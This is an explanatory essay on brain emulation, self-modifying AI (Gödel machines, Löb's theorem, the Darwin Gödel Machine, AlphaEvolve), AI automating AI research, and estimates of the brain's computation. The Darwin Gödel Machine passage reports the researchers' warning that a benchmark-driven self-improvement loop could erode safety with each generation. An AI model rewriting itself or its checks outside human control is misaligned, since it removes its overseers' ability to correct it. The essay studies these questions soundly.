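In September 2026, researchers at Janelia, Cambridge and Google published the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) puts the human proofreading alone at 44 person-years. Within days, hobbyists had virtual flies playing Minecraft, Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most of them don't cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had been trained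 on one track, made little use of what it saw, and failed on other tracks. In some of the other projects, the performance came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the connectome.

The new map is still an advance, because it includes the nerve cord that Eon had to do without. Researchers could now try to make a virtual fly walk using its own circuits.

A commenter on the essay about Eon's fly suspected that a rough copy of a brain might be good enough, because artificial networks keep working after engineers round off their values or delete some connections, and brains evolved to cope with noise. Another commenter replied that those errors are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel out, whereas a model that omits a whole signalling pathway makes the same error everywhere. Small systematic changes can have large effects, as a tiny dose of LSD does on a person's experience.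 The first commenter answered that experiments on a few cells in a dish would expose many such errors. That is plausible, but someone would still have to know which experiments to run.

Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, responded to the publicity by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested a good test in 2008, which is to train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembers the training. If a fly learned to avoid a smell, its emulation should avoid that smell too, and the emulation of an untrained fly should not. A three-rule script would fail this test, and so would Eon's model, which starts from a general wiring diagram and includes no specific memories.

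### How far away a mammal is

In 2025, a consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The cube has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain (roughly 120,000) but about ten times as many synapses (523 million). People have proofread only a small fraction of the map. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

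The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so the real cost with current methods would be higher. Better proofreading software could greatly reduce it.

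Eon is much more optimistic. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon would first need a connectome several hundred times larger than the published cube, and then a way to infer how the cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

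Progress might not be gradual, though. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that if computing power is the last obstacle, emulations of ever larger animals will come before a human one. If the last obstacle is interpreting the scans, the necessary microscopes and computers will already exist, and researchers could move from simple animals to people quite suddenly.

### Which edits need a theory

If the procedure did work on a person, the result would be a human mind in software, which is much easier to change than a brain. Its operators could pause it, save it, make a thousand copies, or restore an earlier version if something went wrong. They could also run it on faster hardware, and at a thousand times human speed it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. None of this requires a theory of how the mind works, just as anyone can copy a computer program without being able to read it.

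Some edits to a brain emulation require knowing how cells work but not how they produce thought. For example, an experimenter who knew how caffeine affects receptors could make the same change throughout the emulation. People have used drugs for thousands of years with little idea of how the chemistry alters their thinking.

It would be much harder to delete one memory without affecting related ones, add knowledge of Finnish, or make the emulation better at mathematics. The experimenter would have to know which of about 100 trillion connections to change, and how. A complete scan gives the current value of each connection but doesn't show what that connection contributes to a memory or skill.

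Trial and error could replace some of this knowledge. The experimenter could change a copy at random, test it, and keep the change if it helped or return to the saved version if it didn't. Thompson found his circuit in roughly this way, but here the experiments would be done on a person. Most random changes to a working brain would presumably make it worse, and tests detect only the faults they are designed to detect, so a copy that passed every test of reasoning could still have lost its affection for its children.

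### Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky on emulations

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson favoured brain emulation because it needs little insight into intelligence. He expected that once emulation became affordable, the first project would include as much detail as it could pay for, to make sure the emulation was sane and cooperative. It would then try many shortcuts, checking after each that the emulation was still sane. He expected the cost to fall by several factors of ten fairly easily, with further savings much harder to find, and competitors to be at most about a year behind.

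Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought the leading project could pull away. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer's wages, the project can use copies of its own best engineers to improve the emulation software. Skilled people stop being scarce, and the only limit is hardware. He wrote the process as an equation:

rate of increase of s = h × e

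Here, s is the project's knowledge, measured in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. More knowledge raises e, which makes knowledge grow faster.

If 2,000 people took five years to produce the first emulation, s would be 10,000. With enough hardware for a million copies, the copies would put in another 10,000 researcher-years in under four days. The pace after that depends on how much e improves as s grows. If each doubling of knowledge also doubles efficiency, further doublings arrive at a steady pace. If it more than doubles efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last until growth reaches some limit.

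Even growth that keeps slowing could be fast by human standards. If each doubling of knowledge raises efficiency by only 41%, every doubling takes longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in about seven and a half months. But Shulman did not estimate the real relationship between knowledge and efficiency. The calculation also assumes that a million copies of a few engineers achieve as much as a million different people, who would have different ideas, and that the copies never have to wait for a slow experiment.

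Hanson replied that a firm that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent it could have earned on them, so they cost it as much as they would cost anyone else. Yudkowsky said that the firm would get them wholesale while its rivals paid retail, and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson is right about a competitive market in which emulations are already for sale, but Shulman was describing the period before that, when only one project can make them cheaply and may prefer not to sell.

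Yudkowsky accepted that one could emulate a bird without knowing how it flies, but thought it a much stronger claim that one could then make the emulation a thousand times more efficient without that knowledge. He argued that anyone who could do this to brain emulations without driving them insane could also make them smarter. He also objected that the corner-cutting experiments would involve torturing and killing people. Hanson answered that an emulation might volunteer, or experiment on itself.

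On efficiency, Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought so too, since early builders wouldn't yet know what they could safely leave out. If a model that simulates the chemistry inside every cell behaves no differently from one that simulates only the spikes, switching to the simpler model might cut the computation by a factor of a thousand. Finding this out takes careful testing but no theory of intelligence, and the switch reduces the computation needed without making the emulation smarter. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against further savings, which would require programmers to replace groups of neurons with something simpler that does the same job, and therefore to know what that job is.

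In his posts on emulation, Hanson assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence would arrive first. Yudkowsky expected AI built from scratch to come before emulations, and so far he looks right. By late 2026, AI systems were solving research-level mathematics problems, while the most advanced brain models were of insects and reproduced only part of insects' behavior.

### Brain-like AI before a faithful copy

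Trying to emulate a brain might also produce a different kind of AI along the way. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008 that partial success could help AI researchers, for instance if they learned to simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system. Bostrom treated this as a danger in *Superintelligence* (2014).

A faithful copy of a person requires a scan of her whole brain, knowledge of how every type of cell behaves, the rules by which synapses change, and a body. A brain-like AI might need only the learning rules and the typical layout of a cortical circuit, with training to supply the rest. Anyone who wants an emulation that can learn has to discover those rules, and would probably do so well before completing the first scan of a whole human brain. They could run the rules without understanding why they produce intelligence.

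Such a system would be dangerous because it could have much of the brain's ability without a person's motives. An emulation, by contrast, starts with the values of someone other people already know. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns and older parts of the brain supply the inborn drives, an engineer who copied only the cortex would get a capable learner with no particular reason to care about anyone. Some supporters of emulation hope that AI with a brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values, but that hope is more reasonable for a complete copy than for a partial one.

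How seriously to take this depends on whether the brain's learning rules are better than those engineers already have. Neuroscientists have known since the 1990s that the order in which two neurons fire can determine whether the synapse between them strengthens or weakens. That discovery has contributed very little to the best AI systems, which still learn by backpropagation. The inborn reward circuits that interest Marblestone might be more useful, and they are also the part of the brain an engineer would most need to copy to get something like human motives.

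## Must an AI understand its own algorithms to modify itself?

An emulated brain would be hard to improve because nobody designed it to be understood. A seed AI is meant to avoid this problem, because its makers would write it so that it can read and improve its own design. People can't do this with their brains. As Yudkowsky pointed out, you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus storing the memory.

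In his view, the makers had to understand the parts of a mind well enough to get the AI started, and the AI would then need the same understanding of itself. It would have to work out what each part of its code is for before it could safely replace that part. This is much easier if whoever designed the part wrote down its purpose.

Earlier attempts had gone badly. Douglas Lenat's program AM used rules of thumb to look for interesting mathematical concepts, and his later program Eurisko could also revise its rules. Both seemed to work well at first, then stalled. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that a fair number of researchers had come to speak of the "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky, however, thought that other researchers should have reused Eurisko's self-modifying rules as a component of something larger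 instead of treating the whole program as a failed hypothesis.

Hall collected arguments on both sides. On one side, chimpanzees learn but will never build a chimp-level AI, and fast learners need a strong inductive bias, which restricts what they can learn. On the other, evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so if every such search stalled, life should have stopped at single cells. Science has also kept learning, although every scientist has limits. Hall found the argument from science the most convincing, because anyone who can build one machine of human-level intelligence can build a scientific community of them.

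His argument is a decent reply to the claim that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, but it assumes that the human-level machine already exists. It also weakens the case for a seed AI that can read its own design, because scientists got better at science by improving their instruments, theories and institutions, without rewriting their brains.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Under the strictest plan for self-modification, a program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described this plan in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named the program after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

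The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. Its makers also give it axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, and whatever they know about how the environment reacts. One more axiom defines utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works like this:

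1. The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs. Each of them can also propose a rewrite.
2. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement, that carrying out the proposed rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the searcher or everything.

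"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. A proof that the present rewrite beats this option therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls every rewrite "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the searcher the machine started with.

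Some of the proofs might be easy. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating the utility of either. If a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and take almost no time to carry out, a short proof may be enough.

Finding the proofs is much harder. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1 part in 10^20. If that program takes 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search takes on the order of 10^23 steps, or about three years on a computer doing 10^15 steps a second. If the program has 30 instructions instead, the search takes about 30 billion years. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal in that its running time grows no faster with the difficulty of the problem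 than the best program's. But that result ignores constant factors, which here are 10^20 and 10^30. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would have to use the original searcher to find the proof that justifies the first rewrite.

Schmidhuber also acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, however good. But his machine shows that people can build a self-modifying system without knowing in advance what the improvements will be. They need an exact description of the machine and its goal, and enough knowledge of the environment to prove something useful about it, but they don't need to know anything about brains.

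### Why a proof system can't vouch for its equal

Suppose a machine of this type considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs. The machine can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general assurance that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to that assurance. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises the theorem as saying that if a proof system trusts itself about a statement, it can immediately prove that statement.

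The reasoning is short. Let φ be the statement "this rewrite is safe", and suppose the system has proved that if φ has a proof, φ is true. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then φ is true". The system can now argue:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. S and the fact that S has a proof together imply φ, so φ has a proof too.
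4. By the trust we assumed, φ is true.

These steps prove that if S has a proof, then φ is true. That statement is S itself, so the system has proved S, and φ follows. It has "proved" the rewrite safe without examining it. The same argument would work if φ were "2 + 2 = 5". A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could prove anything, so its proofs would be worthless.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they found that an agent can prove its successor's logical theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. Each generation would then be able to prove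 less than the one before, rather than improving.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that even before an agent rewrites itself, it can't affirm that its present reasoning is sound. Weaver mentions a simple way around this, where the agent forbids a successor it builds to act and uses it only as an assistant that looks for proofs. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. He writes that the problem becomes much harder if the successor has to act by itself, and his proposed solution relies on a nonstandard kind of reasoning.

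None of this makes self-modification impossible. Engineers replace working software every day without a proof that their own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem limits agents that demand certainty, and Stuart Armstrong noticed that it doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for such agents. In one, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it decides, a plan that involves changing itself can't beat a plan that produces the same behaviour without the change.

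Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything at the start has no later self to trust, and no real machine could plan that thoroughly. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, they have to assume that its decisions don't work against each other. They call the resulting self-trust "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with something more realistic. So the theory of how a mind could trust an improved version of itself is still at an early stage. It concerns logic and decisions, and neuroscientists have no particular advantage in developing it.

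### Rewriting by trial

The most direct attempt to build a self-rewriting program dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Giving a programming agent a new testing tool sounds useful, for example, but the tool might confuse the language model that has to use it. The researchers therefore chose to make each change and measure the result.

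Their machine modifies a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
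2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step matters because a worse agent sometimes leads to a better one. In the main experiment, the score dipped twice along the line of agents that produced the best one. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always continued from the latest working version, the results were worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

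After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy. Some of the best agent's lead on those tasks was probably luck, as usually happens when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores, but the rise to 30.7% on the full set doesn't have that problem.

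A competent programmer might have made the same changes. Later agents could view particular lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. These changes helped other models too. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

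Zhang and colleagues also tested whether *self*-modification helped. In a control experiment, the original agent wrote every change, and the gains soon tapered off. An agent that is better at programming therefore also seems to be better at improving its own code, which is the feedback people hoped for from a seed AI.

It was still far from a seed AI. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't change during the run on SWE-bench, so the system was improving only the software around the model. It also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees, and the result fell short of the best commercial agents of the time. The experiment measured only how well the agent solved benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, the loop could make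 the agent worse in that respect with each generation.

Several successors remove some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

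### AlphaEvolve and the people who set its problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a similar search to improve programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The best programs go into the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system keeps the population varied, for instance in program length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

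*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists some of AlphaEvolve's uses, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. Training a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so AlphaEvolve can help speed up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. DeepMind said at the launch that one such improvement had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small improvement to the process by which an AI system produces its own next version.

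Results like these took a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after seeing early results. They had to understand very well what would count as a solution, but they didn't need to know how to solve the problem. The method itself is not hard to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

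### Why a model doesn't simply edit its weights

All these systems edit programs that people can read. The language model inside them is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which it has no access to while it runs. The computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, but the weights are never part of the text, much as a person's synapses are never in her field of vision.

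Somebody could give an agent access to the file containing its weights. But the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion weights, which would fill a million-token context window 405,000 times even at one token each. The agent could write programs to analyse the file, much like a neuroscientist who has a perfect scan of a brain and can undo any experiment. That is much better access than a person has to her own brain, but the agent would still have to interpret the weights.

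Interpreting a trained model is hard because each weight contributes to many different answers. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, 0.8 and 0.2. Its answer to question A is the first weight, its answer to question B is the sum of the two, and both answers should be 1. B is right, but A comes out as 0.8. Raising the first weight to 1 corrects A but changes B to 1.2, so we also have to lower the second weight to 0. Nobody can trace these effects by looking at a model with 405 billion weights.

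Training finds such combinations without anyone having to see them. An AI agent can change a model's weights without understanding any of them, by writing a better training program or preparing better examples and then running the training. Zhang and colleagues left training out of their experiment because it is expensive for a large model. AI companies routinely change weights through training, with people in charge, and AI systems are doing more and more of the work.

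### How much AI research AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Claude is also good at experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

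METR ran a similar test with a less impressive result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose contributors have made training a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that people now put in about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. It gave six AI models a version already close to the record and let them spend up to $10,000, enough to buy a speedup of about 4% at the human price. The AI models have made only small contributions.

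The two results are compatible. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. Anthropic says its speedups depend heavily on how much the starting program can be improved. In the speedrun, people had already made most of the easy improvements.

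Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 points in past sessions where its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. But at 127 points where the researcher had made a good choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

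In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. These figures and the share of merged code come from the company, which benefits if its product looks capable. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

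Claude could write most of the code without doubling the pace of the work, because writing code is only part of it. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and an AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% still takes as long as before, so the work as a whole goes about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this effect, since its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

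Whether the pace picks up from here depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Cunningham and eight co-authors modelled this. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it whenever a model's abilities help produce better models, and others only when that feedback is strong enough to need no people. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they consider, which include shortages of data, computing power and experiments, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates a loose first draft.

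### What a self-modifying AI has to understand

An AI can improve its tools, code or training by trial and error if somebody can score the results and undo the failures. This takes roughly the knowledge of a good programmer, and neither the AI nor its makers have to understand how the trained model works internally. Editing particular weights by hand would require a theory of the trained model, and researchers have only fragments of one. Guaranteeing that every change is an improvement would require an exact description of the machine, its goal and its surroundings, as well as a way around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. A theory of the brain would be necessary only for a system copied from a brain, and then only for some changes.

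Trial and error works badly when nobody can score the result, such as whether a new version would keep its makers' goals in unfamiliar situations. To judge that, the makers need a theory of what they want the machine to do and why its design will keep doing it. Yudkowsky's demand for deep understanding is still most convincing for this kind of problem.

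## How much computation does a human brain perform, and what does that bound?

Trial and error can replace a theory only if the experimenters have enough computing power to run their experiments. The human brain is the only working example of a general intelligence from which to judge how much computation one needs. Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do the brain's tasks equally well, because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic that they could count directly.

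One of the most thorough estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. In his personal judgment, 10^15 is "more likely than not" enough, given the right software, and the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 is under 10%. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low numbers.

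### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relied mainly on a multiplication that many people had done before him:

1. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. Each one receives a signal, or spike, between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average.
3. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.
4. Each arrival costs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

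Earlier authors often assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second per neuron. Carlsmith used a lower rate because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, neurons in the cortex averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The low figure, 1 FLOP, is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. The high figure includes extra computation for the way this effect builds up and fades, and for details that researchers haven't identified yet. Carlsmith thought that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, would also take no more than about 100 FLOP per spike.

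A computer also has to work out when each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons fires. A very crude model that does one FLOP per neuron every hundredth of a second needs 10^13 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOP per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considered the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than the tasks require.

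Carlsmith's range depends heavily on counting a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would do a thousand updates per synapse each second instead of at most one, and would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The range also leaves out most other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that drift between cells, because they tend to be slower or less precisely aimed. The brain could depend heavily on these signals even if they add little to the total computation.

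### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based his estimate on the retina, whose job robots could already do, instead of counting synapses. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million patches of an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. He estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. In another version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, he compared the brain's 1,500 grams with the retina's 0.02 grams of circuitry, which makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy and gives nearly the same answer.

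An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the bigger uncertainty is whether Moravec's programs do everything the retina does. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks need 10^7 FLOP/s or more per cell. For the million cells that send signals to the brain, that comes to 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up by the brain's weight relative to the retina's would then give nearly 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave little weight to either estimate because the networks may use more computation than necessary and the retina may not be representative of the cortex.

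Chess results do little to confirm Moravec's estimate, although he thought they supported it. By his measure, the machines that reached world-champion level had about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. But if the brain's total were ten times higher, the fraction would be a three-hundredth, which sounds just as plausible.

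### What the brain's energy supply allows

Physics limits how much any device can compute with a given supply of energy. Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) summarises, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

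To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, we have to assume that a computer can imitate what the brain does with each bit it erases using about one FLOP. This assumption may not hold. For example, a stream uses very little energy to form an eddy, but simulating the eddy accurately takes a lot of arithmetic. Carlsmith admits the argument isn't conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit.

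Real neurons probably don't get close to this limit. A 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, found that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If the whole brain did the same, it would handle roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. This very rough estimate agrees fairly well with the synapse count.

### What more detail costs

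All these estimates assume that a computer can ignore most of the chemistry inside cells. A brain emulation may not be able to, and Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what it would cost to include more and more detail:

| What the model tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
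| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^16 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Chemical concentrations | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Each FLOP/s figure is the number of items multiplied by the updates per second and the FLOP per update. The figures range so widely because finer detail increases both the number of items and the updates per second. Going from chemical concentrations to individual molecules means tracking 10^7 times as many items and updating each 10^11 times as often, which multiplies the FLOP/s by 10^18. The figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that the method used in the rest of the table would give 10^19 for spiking neurons.

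Most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured levels of detail that would need 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's lower range is compatible with this, since he asked only how much computation it takes to do the brain's tasks.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s. They got 2019 from the trend in supercomputers and 2042 from the trend in ordinary computers. The 2019 date was much too early, since Japan's Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about a billion dollars.

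### How complicated is one neuron?

The best evidence for a much higher estimate comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They took a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output from its input, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron.

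Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his middle estimate.

This is an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate that neuron, since a smaller network might do as well. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron using a model with fewer than 10,000 parameters, while the earlier network had millions. If each parameter requires about two FLOP per millisecond, the total for the brain falls to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

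A neuron's branches may also add less computation than their shape suggests. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs (1,000 FLOP) and then decides whether to fire (10 FLOP). Suppose instead that ten branches each add up 100 inputs and make their own 10-FLOP decision, and the cell body then combines the ten results and decides whether to fire. The total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more branch decisions than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. But this assumes that the computer was already processing every input at every time step. The increase would be much larger for a program that did arithmetic only when a spike arrived.

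It's also unclear how much of a neuron's complicated behaviour is useful. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by trying to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would work.

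To show how counting parts can mislead, Carlsmith applies the method to a computer chip, Nvidia's V100. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, each able to switch about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per switch and conclude that it does 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually does about 10^14, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Brains may contain similar redundancy, since large groups of neurons often seem to represent a single quantity. Byrnes, who thinks programmers can replace bizarre biological mechanisms with simple code, has argued that about 10^14 FLOP/s would probably be enough for human-level AI.

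### Enough is not the same as needed

With the right algorithm, the amount of computation the brain performs is enough to run an AGI, so it is an upper bound on what an AGI needs. Nobody knows the exact figure. An overestimate still gives a valid upper bound, though a loose one, but an underestimate doesn't. The evidence from Beniaguev and colleagues therefore casts doubt on the claim that 10^15 is enough, while evidence of redundancy in the brain only suggests that an AGI could run on less.

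Christiano thought there might also be a partial argument for a lower bound. He expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, no machine could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, and it would be hard to prove, because somebody would have to identify such a task and rule out every better method. Even if the limit held for some tasks, an AGI could do most of its work with far less computation.

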